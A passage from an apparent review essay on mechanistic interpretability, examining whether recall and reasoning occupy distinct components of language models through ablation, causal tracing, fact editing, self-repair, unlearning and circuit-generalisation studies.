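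The prompts may explain the result. A typical recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. It is almost three times as long, and it contains the answer. Other reasoning prompts are puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad, which give a few sentences in a language such as Chickasaw with English translations and ask the model to translate new ones. Both kinds of reasoning prompt supply the facts, so the model can succeed without retrieving much from its weights. This would explain why damage to recall spared reasoning. The "reasoning" components could also be components for reading long prompts.

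### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

Other experiments distinguish these possibilities better. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of the weights that few inputs share, then checked which tasks the model did worse on. They chose what to remove without comparing recall with reasoning.

Merullo and colleagues use curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) rises as the weights move in some direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss is sharply curved along the directions that the passage depends on. Different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over a lot of text makes these directions look nearly flat, while directions that many inputs share stay curved. Removing the flat directions should therefore remove whatever the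 model uses only for a few inputs.

For a weight matrix W, let a be the activations that enter it and g the gradients of the loss at its output. Merullo and colleagues estimate two matrices from about 20 million tokens of text:

A = E[a aᵀ] and G = E[g gᵀ]

Each has eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the activations or gradients load on it. If A has eigenvectors v_j with eigenvalues μ_j, and G has eigenvectors u_i with eigenvalues λ_i, then W is a sum of simple pieces:

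W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

The curvature along each piece is approximately λ_i μ_j. The edit keeps the pieces with the largest products until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the remaining C_ij to zero. For example, suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, and their sum is 20. The first is 60% of the total, so the edit would delete the other three pieces.

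Merullo and colleagues applied this to the MLP blocks in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model whose training data are public. They chose the layers and the threshold mainly for their effect on passages the model had memorised word for word. Exact recitation of such passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The table shows how accuracy changed on a selection of other tasks, in per cent correct.

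| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Questions about entities (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |
| Logical deduction with five objects | 40.4 | 40.4 | 100% |
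| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 63% |

The most convincing comparison is between the two versions of TriviaQA. The model did about equally well on both before the edit, but afterwards its score fell 13 points when it had to answer from memory and only 4 when it could read the answer. The edit left logical reasoning largely intact, but not arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, including the final sum of 20, 80 and 160, but then gave 220 instead of the original's 260.

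Object counting and a task about following directions (which fell from 70.8% to 62.4%) don't fit the claim that reasoning survives, unless one classes them as arithmetic. The losses in factual recall were uneven too. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original level. Since common facts are also stored facts, the edit separates widely shared weights from rarely used ones. It separates recall from reasoning only to the extent that recall depends on the rarely used weights and reasoning on the shared ones. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks are more sensitive. The vulnerable weight directions might hold memorised material, or they might hold precise mechanisms that few inputs use.

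An edit can also reduce a model's recitation of passages more than its recall of facts. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, a method that learns which individual weights to switch off to suppress chosen passages. Balanced Subnet reduced the recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, but TriviaQA only fell to 76.6% and multi-step arithmetic to 27.2%. It was much less effective on famous quotations, which it was not trained on. The model still recited 60% of them exactly, compared with 16% after the curvature edit.

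The opposite damage, in which a model keeps its stored facts but can't find facts in the prompt, also exists. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for attention heads that retrieve information from a long text when the answer doesn't simply repeat the words of the relevant passage. Earlier methods scored a head by where it attends. Gema and colleagues score what it writes. If a head gives a position the weight α, the position's contribution to the answer's logit is

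φ = α · uᵀ W_O v

where v is the value vector at that position, W_O turns it into the head's output, and u is the direction that raises the logit of the answer. In their illustration, the text mentions the Eiffel Tower and the answer is the name Yuki. One head gives the tower a weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. A head's final score compares its contributions from the relevant passage with those from the rest of the text.

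Gema and colleagues then ablated the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with average ones. Retrieval, measured by overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating random heads made little difference, as did ablating 50 heads that contribute strongly to the answer's logit from elsewhere in the text. With the highest-scoring heads ablated, the model still performed near its original level at naming the country a city is in, answering 100 popular factual questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Retrieval also fell almost to zero in four of the five other models they tested, and to about 0.1 in the fifth.

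The same ablation in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on stories in which the model has to track an object as it moves. Results on single-step retrieval suggest that the model could no longer retrieve the facts it was supposed to combine, which is a simpler explanation than a loss of reasoning. Without those results, Gema and colleagues might have concluded that they had found reasoning heads.

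Together, the curvature edit and the head ablation amount to a double dissociation. The curvature edit impairs recall of stored facts and mostly spares the use of facts in the prompt, while the head ablation does the reverse. The evidence is weaker than a double dissociation within one model, because it comes from different models and different kinds of component, but it consistently supports a distinction between information stored in the weights and information given in the prompt. The questions used by Fartale and colleagues differ in the same way, since their recall questions draw on the weights and their reasoning questions supply the facts. Their result may well reflect the same distinction.

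### Chaining stored facts

A prompt like the one about Dallas tests reasoning better because it adds a step without moving the facts into the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) uses many such prompts to study Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers first looked for the directions that carry concepts a model could put into words, then found that the model also uses these directions for intermediate results it does not state.

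Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they compute how a small change in the residual stream h at position t would change the final layer at that position and every later one, and average over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying this by the matrix that turns final vectors into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to a single context. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the vectors that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

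When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far the activation extends along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept takes effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the concept to reach the answer, and that the swap doesn't work only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for 8.

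The researchers also tested whether the J-space was special or just one of many places where an intermediate concept could be altered. Without using the lens, they built a representation of each concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split this representation into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for about 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the rest. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the rest changed the answer in only 6%.

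The model does other tasks without using the J-space, even when the relevant concept is in it. After a Spanish passage, the lens shows "Spanish" whatever the model has to do next. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changes the model's answer when it has to name the language or a well-known author who wrote in it (García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo). When the model has to continue the passage, the same swap makes no difference, and the model still writes fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues found this contrast across eight passages. This is good evidence that a model can hold the same information in two forms and use different forms for different tasks.

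Finally, they suppressed the J-space more generally. At each token they found the ten most active directions, kept any that matched likely next words, and removed the rest across a band of layers. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's score on the two-step prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification and copying answers out of a text, but it did much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

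The ablated model also did badly on TriviaQA, where it had to produce stored facts unaided, and this complicates any claim that simple recall survives. Gurnee and colleagues mention one-step factual recall as an example of a task that can proceed without the J-space, but the factual tests where performance held up let the model choose from listed options or copy from a text. Quiz questions often describe their subject indirectly, so some may need an unspoken intermediate step. The ablation may also have removed the answer itself, since the answer may be active in the J-space well before it becomes a likely next word.

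Plain recall can read from the J-space. In prompts such as "the capital of France is", swapping the direction for France with the one for China made the model answer as though the prompt had named China. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries. These results show that the J-space can influence recall, but not that recall requires it. Still, they suggest that the J-space is less like a component for reasoning than like the hand-over described earlier, a common format in which one lookup can leave its result for the next.

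Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded to the study at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study. In that theory, the brain broadcasts selected information through a "global workspace". Dehaene and colleagues consider the finding a landmark, but point out that the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, rather than a dedicated population of units. It is therefore separate in a weaker sense than a layer or a head, because nobody could remove it by deleting part of the network. They also suspect that the estimate of about 25 simultaneous concepts is too high, since several active words may describe one idea. If so, it is hard to say how many separate thoughts an ablation of ten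 directions removes.

They were also concerned that the study had not fully shown that information enters the workspace in an all-or-none way. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this by adding an experiment in which they fed the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other.

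### Where the dividing lines fall

If recall and reasoning had fixed places in a model, different methods should find them in roughly the same layers, but they don't. Fartale and colleagues place reasoning in the late layers, although their own table contradicts this. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, place it in the middle layers. They gave Qwen3-8B sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern in different words, and trained a classifier to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary. The classifier transferred best to the other vocabulary when it used the middle layers. In a second model, ablating the heads that their measure associates with combining information harmed reasoning more than ablating random heads did.

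Zhang and colleagues call one of their contrasts a double dissociation, by which they mean that the abstract pattern becomes easier to read from the middle layers while the identity of the words becomes harder to read. This contrast compares two classifiers and doesn't involve damaging two sets of components, so it can't show that the model could do either task without the components used for the other.

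*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. Its prompts give the truth values of some letters, then a logical expression, then a question about the expression's value. In four models, ablating the truth values had the most effect in the early layers, ablating the expression in the middle layers, and ablating the question in the late layers. The order was the same when the expression came before the truth values. In two-step problems, the models also used the truth values in later layers. Depth therefore seems to track the stage of a computation, and any task with more stages will show more activity late in the network. Comparing short factual questions with long puzzles could then appear to reveal "reasoning layers" in a model that has no layers specifically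 for reasoning. The study included only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly (75% of pairs for Qwen3-8B but 38% for Llama-3.1-8B), so its account is limited to successful reasoning.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* looks for important attention heads without testing them one at a time. Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from a small number of measurements, and it works when most of the signal is zero. Here the signal is the importance of each head, so the technique suits a capability that depends on a few heads and might miss one that depends slightly on hundreds. The paper reports critical heads for several capabilities, in models of different sizes. Its example of five heads for mathematics gives yet another division, between mathematics and general knowledge, and describing it doesn't require a general category of reasoning.

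Arithmetic shows most clearly that the maps don't match.

| Intervention | What suffered | What survived | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing flat weight directions (Merullo and colleagues) | Stored facts, especially rare ones | Facts in the prompt, most logic | Suffered |
| Suppressing the J-space (Gurnee and colleagues) | Two-step prompts, quiz questions | Multiple choice, copying from a text | Suffered more without written working |
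| Ablating 50 retrieval heads (Gema and colleagues) | Facts in the prompt, alone or combined | Stored facts | Survived |
| Ablating five heads (*Compressed Sensing*) | Mathematics | General knowledge, fluent text | Suffered |

Arithmetic behaves like a stored fact in the curvature and retrieval-head experiments, but more like reasoning in the J-space experiments. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down any steps, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. In the compressed-sensing result, arithmetic is separate from both recall and reasoning. These results probably differ partly because "arithmetic" covers different tasks, and "reasoning" may cover just as many. In arithmetic, for example, a model may have memorised the answer to 47 + 23, or have specialised machinery for it, while a word problem also requires a plan.

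### What a double dissociation proves

The most obvious rival explanation for a dissociation is that one task is harder. General damage could make the model fail the harder task while its performance on the easier one still looks normal. Tasks with many steps are especially vulnerable, because errors accumulate. If an ablation raises the chance of a mistake from 5% to 20% at every step of every task, accuracy on a one-step task falls from 95% to 80%. On a ten-step task, where every step has to be right, it falls from 60% to 11%. Someone comparing the two might conclude that the ablation had destroyed reasoning and largely spared recall, even though it had affected each step equally.

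A double dissociation rules out the simplest form of this explanation, in which both tasks draw on a single resource and accuracy on each rises with the amount available. Suppose recall is worse after ablation X than after ablation Y. Then X must leave less of the resource than Y does, so reasoning cannot be better after X than after Y. A double dissociation requires recall to be worse and reasoning to be better after X, so the two tasks cannot depend on one resource alone. Fartale and colleagues have the right design for this argument, but their small numbers are the main reason to hesitate over it.

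The other studies mostly report single dissociations, so they need another way to rule out task difficulty as the explanation. The result for the five mathematics heads is the most open to that explanation, if the mathematics took more steps than the general-knowledge questions. Difficulty could also explain the result for the retrieval heads. The stored facts that the model could still recall without them were easy, such as the countries of well-known cities, whereas the retrieval task was hard enough that the intact model scored only 0.401. Testing recall of obscure facts would have made the comparison fairer.

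Difficulty alone would predict the opposite of what the curvature edit did. The edit left accuracy on the five-object deduction problems at 40.4%, but harmed factual questions that the model had been getting right about 80% of the time. Several results in the J-space study also count against difficulty as the explanation. After ablation, Sonnet 4.5 was worse than Haiku 4.5 at some tasks and close to its normal level at others, so it had not simply become a weaker model. Its performance on GSM8K depended on whether it wrote out its working, although the problems were the same. The swaps don't depend on difficulty at all, because general damage wouldn't make a model answer 6 instead of 8 whenever someone replaces its representation of a spider with that of an ant.

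Even a double dissociation found with thousands of prompts and tasks of equal difficulty would show only that the two sets of prompts depend on partly different components, not which difference between the prompts was responsible. Questions about capitals in English and in French might well show a double dissociation because the model has to process different words, but that wouldn't mean it has separate faculties for geography. To isolate reasoning, researchers would want to vary the number of steps and the source of the facts independently, in a single model. The prompts could ask for one stored fact, two stored facts chained together, one fact from a passage, or two facts from a passage chained together. An ablation that impaired both kinds of two-step question but neither kind of one-step question would be much better evidence for a reasoning component than any of the results so far.

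Even this would not prove that the network contains two modules, each doing one job. *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a small artificial network that read printed words by way of their meanings, using the same units and connections for all of them. When Plaut damaged the connections that map spelling to meaning, the network made more errors on abstract words than on concrete ones. Severe damage to another set of connections, which pull a rough meaning towards the nearest correct one, had the opposite effect. This happened because concrete words had meanings with more features, and so had come to benefit more from the second set of connections. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have different effects depending on which connections they removed, which is a reason not to rely on a single ablation.

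A description of how shared connections treat different inputs would be as useful for forecasting as a description of separate modules. But the labels people might give components after seeing a double dissociation would mislead a forecaster. Someone who had seen only Plaut's second lesion might call the damaged part the concrete-word system and expect abstract words to bypass it, although every word passes through it.

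## Whether location tells what a change will do

According to premise 2, researchers know what the components C compute. If they do, they should be able to predict what altering C will do. This is easier than predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because the model, the capability and the prompts can all stay the same.

### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one MLP block so that the model completes a prompt with a chosen false answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They edited an early-to-middle layer because their causal traces, averaged over many facts, peaked there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the trace of an individual fact shows where to edit it.

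They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. ROME and a successor, MEMIT, work well at layers 4 to 9, but many of the traces pointed elsewhere, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers. If p is the probability of the false answer, the success of an edit is

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

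so an edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.99 scores about 0.99.

Tracing effects were a poor guide to where to edit, because edits were generally no more successful at layers with larger effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

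ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning (further training of selected weights) on five editing tasks.

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Ordinary | Make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Ordinary | Make the answer to the noised prompt more likely |
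| Fact erasure | Ordinary | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Ordinary | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make the true answer more likely |

Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most, about 3 points, on fact forcing with fine-tuning, compared with about 1.5 elsewhere. Fact forcing copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

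Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over several layers, and that an edit at another layer can override it. Causal tracing was still of some use to editors because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The study covers only short English prompts about simple facts, but the result held in a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL and with a different localisation method.

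### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers often edit a suspected location, see the behaviour change as expected, and conclude that the location was right. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads.

Wang and Veitch began with inference-time intervention, an existing method that trains a probe (a simple classifier) on each head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads whose probes do best, then adds a vector to each one's output, pointing from the average activation for false answers towards the average for true ones. They scored the edited model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16, by a margin that would almost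 never arise by chance.

This looks like good evidence that truthfulness depends on those heads. But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the edit, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor edit. To compare the locations fairly, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit available at each. They trained the model on pairs of true and false answers, allowing it to learn only a change of the form

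r_new = r + (a · o) W b

where r is the vector leaving the attention layer, o contains the outputs of all its heads, and W maps those outputs into the residual stream. Training learns a, which sets the strength of the edit, and b, which sets its direction. To confine the edit to certain heads, they set b to zero for all the others.

With this edit, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training across every head, but 16 random heads often did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well as the full set. None of those five had an accurate probe.

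The edit is only partly local because b is restricted to the chosen heads but a is not, so an edit that writes through one head can respond to every head in the layer. The choice of head does seem to matter, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the best results. But the probes didn't identify the heads that did, and the success of an edit at the selected heads was not evidence that those heads were special.

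Wang and Veitch point out that "localised" can mean different things. In the weakest sense, it means only that an edit at this location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows. In the strongest sense, it means that the location is unique or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires something close to the strongest sense, because otherwise the behaviour could change while those heads stay the same.

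### Self-repair

An edit can succeed at a component that the model did not rely on. Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, by doing little harm even when the model did rely on the ablated component. The name-mover heads were an early example. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied such self-repair across a whole model by comparing two measures. A component's *direct effect* is what its output adds directly to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let later components respond.

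In this invented example, the direct effect of head A is 0.5.

| Component | Contribution to the answer's logit | After ablating head A |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +0.5 | 0 |
| A later head | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| A later MLP block | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Sum | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The logit falls by only 0.2, so judging by the ablation alone would underestimate head A's contribution by more than half. The later head now makes up for part of the lost contribution, and the MLP block, which had been partly cancelling head A's output, has less to cancel. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect, which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

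McGrath and colleagues found both responses in a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP blocks that had been suppressing the leading answer suppressed it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout but still compensated for the ablations.

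When Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text, the amount of repair varied widely from one token to the next, which makes the average harder to correct for. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. The neurons responsible also varied. Among the tokens where repair was strongest in one model, no neuron was one of the ten largest contributors on more than 16%.

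Some of the repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

Suppose the logit was 10, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, rather than −0.5, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. They first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but now think that many instances may be side effects of putting a model into a state that no real input would produce.

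They are not too worried about how repair affects the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and an important one still stands out after partial repair. Borderline components are harder to classify, and on narrow tasks the repair can be complete.

Layers can partly cancel each other's output even when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly oppose what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next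 layer's correction changed to match. What a layer writes is therefore an unreliable guide to what later layers receive. This correction can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern.

Shah and colleagues fitted scores to the results of many random ablations of image classifiers. These scores predicted the effects of new ablations better, but they worked best when the new ablations were the same size as those used for fitting. In one classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual effects fell from 0.65 to 0.48 when the researchers removed 10% of the components at a time instead of 5%. Such scores can be useful without explaining what any component computes, but they predict the effects of further ablations rather than the intact model's behaviour on new inputs.

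### Removing knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove certain knowledge, the forget set, from a trained model while keeping the rest. Localisation could help with this even if it doesn't help with rewriting facts, since deleting knowledge would seem to require finding it. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that localisation does help if researchers look for the right thing.

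Guo and colleagues distinguish two stages of factual recall. In the lookup stage, MLP blocks add information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later components turn that information into an answer. Methods that measure effects on the output, including causal tracing, tend to select extraction components. They reasoned that an edit there would leave the information in the stream, where the model might still use it to answer a differently worded question.

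They tested this in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by changing the sport that the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only those layers and compared the result with fine-tuning either the components that tracing selected or the whole model. On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, a format the edit had not used, models with edited lookup layers beat the other methods by more than 40% at giving the new answer. Edits based on tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which agrees with the finding of Hase and colleagues.

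An edited model may still contain knowledge that no longer appears in its answers. Relearning tests check for this by training the edited model briefly to see whether the knowledge returns. In one version, researchers retrain the model on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half. If the facts are independent, training on one half can't teach the model the other, so any recovery suggests that the information was still in the weights. In the athletes task, retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

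The relearning test can distinguish between editing methods only on suitable facts. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half of them taught the model to answer "basketball" for the other half, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods. It couldn't on a more varied set of facts either, because no edited model relearned much. The evidence that lookup edits resist relearning therefore comes from one task. Guo and colleagues also used probes to show that lookup edits left less information about the original sport in the activations, but this comparison somewhat favours their method because they had used probes to choose the layers to edit.

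Later work is less encouraging. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, as showing that success in unlearning does not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. This could mean that location doesn't matter for unlearning, or that the methods find the wrong locations. Experiments on an ordinary model can't settle the question, because nobody knows where its knowledge is. Checking one localisation method against another would show only whether the two agree.

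### Choosing the location during training

Researchers can get around this by deciding in advance where knowledge will go. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025), which uses a variant called selective gradient masking, do this by controlling which weights each piece of training text can change. Training normally adjusts every weight θ_i a little in the direction that reduces the loss L. With a mask, the update becomes

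θ_i ← θ_i − η m_i ∂L/∂θ_i

where η is the step size, and m_i is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The model still uses all its weights to process the text, but it can learn from that text only in the chosen ones. If developers later want to remove the knowledge, they know which weights to alter.

Boglioni and colleagues used such masks to build models that learned particular information in known locations. They randomly drew 1,200 profiles from PANORAMA, a dataset of invented people, including details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. Training on each group could change only its own 5% of the weights that the masks covered, scattered at random through the network, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. The models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, kept nearly all their general ability. The largest change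 on four standard benchmarks was about 4%.

The researchers then tried to remove three of the groups. They compared three existing methods with an "oracle", a simple method that was given the locations of the weights that held the information. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, suppressed the information almost as well as the oracle but lost slightly more general ability. However, its changes barely distinguished the weights that held the information from those that didn't, with an AUC-ROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The oracle scored 0.915.

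A relearning test showed the difference more clearly. Boglioni and colleagues trained each altered model to answer questions about other invented people, then prompted it 200 times to see whether it would produce the forgotten email addresses. Two existing methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, left a large share of the addresses recoverable. SimNPO left fewer, and the oracle left the fewest. For numerical details, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant to recovery.

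So a method can remove knowledge from a model's answers without finding where the knowledge is, but finding it seems to make at least some removals last longer. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of location, because the oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO. The scattered weights are artificial, and in an ordinary model the same weights may serve both the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) finds that, with the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms, models that kept the two kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

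Masking during training makes premise 1 much easier to defend, because the developer has arranged where the knowledge is stored instead of inferring it. But developers have to decide before or during training what they may later want to remove, and they have to recognise the relevant text. The invented people appear only in text that the researchers labelled, whereas knowledge about a real subject could also enter through unlabelled text, which could change any weight.

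### Storage and control

Hase and colleagues reply in defence of localisation that causal tracing and editing have different aims. Causal tracing is used to find where a model carries information as it processes a prompt, while editing depends on where a change would best alter the model's output. A component that carries the information can therefore be a poor place to edit. A successful edit also doesn't show that the information was stored in the edited component, and it can leave that information available through other routes.

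The reply is convincing up to a point. A forecaster wants to know what the unaltered model will do, and the editing results don't show that causal tracing is wrong about which activations carry a fact. But if editing addresses a different question, a successful edit can't confirm what a component does, and many studies have used edits for that purpose.

The work of Guo and colleagues suggests what better support for premise 2 would look like. They used an account of what happens at each stage to predict that lookup edits would carry over to a new question format, and the edits did. Selecting the components with the largest effects on the output would have favoured the wrong edit. Their prediction was still about altered models, but it could have failed, and it concerned inputs unlike those used for the edit.

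Self-repair raises a problem that the reply doesn't address. When self-repair comes from backup components, the model has more than one way to produce the same answer. Knowing which components it uses on the prompts studied would then not be enough to predict which ones it will use on other prompts.

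## Whether components keep their role on unfamiliar inputs

Premise 3 requires that on new inputs the model still uses the components C, and that C still computes the same thing. When the inputs change, one of four things can happen.

| Outcome | Inside the model | Observable sign on the new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The same components do the same job | The old circuit still reproduces the model's answers, and interventions on it have their old effects |
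| Change of role | The same components do a different job | Ablating them still changes the answer, but they attend to or write something different |
| Substitution | Other components do the job | The model succeeds, the old circuit alone does not, and a new search finds other components |
| Breakdown | No components do the job | The model does no better than guessing, and altering the intermediate result no longer shifts its answer as expected |

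Only reuse satisfies premise 3. A model can also answer correctly after a change of role or a substitution, so good performance on the new inputs doesn't show that the old components produced it. Ablating C may do little harm even if the model was relying on it, because of self-repair. A wrong answer doesn't prove a breakdown, since C may have played its usual role while other components outweighed it.

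### Sentences that should defeat the algorithm

According to Wang and colleagues, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small finds the names in a sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this account on a different kind of sentence, in which both names occur twice. John and Mary go to the store as usual, but a remark that Mary was happy comes before John gives anyone a drink. The algorithm would discard both names and have nothing left to output. A longer variant adds that Mary sat on a bench, so "Mary" occurs three times. A version of the algorithm that discards the most frequent name would then wrongly answer "John".

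GPT-2 small still tended to prefer "Mary". The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each type.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Correct name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A difference of 2.12 means the correct name is about eight times as probable as the other, and a difference of 1.23 means it is between three and four times as probable.

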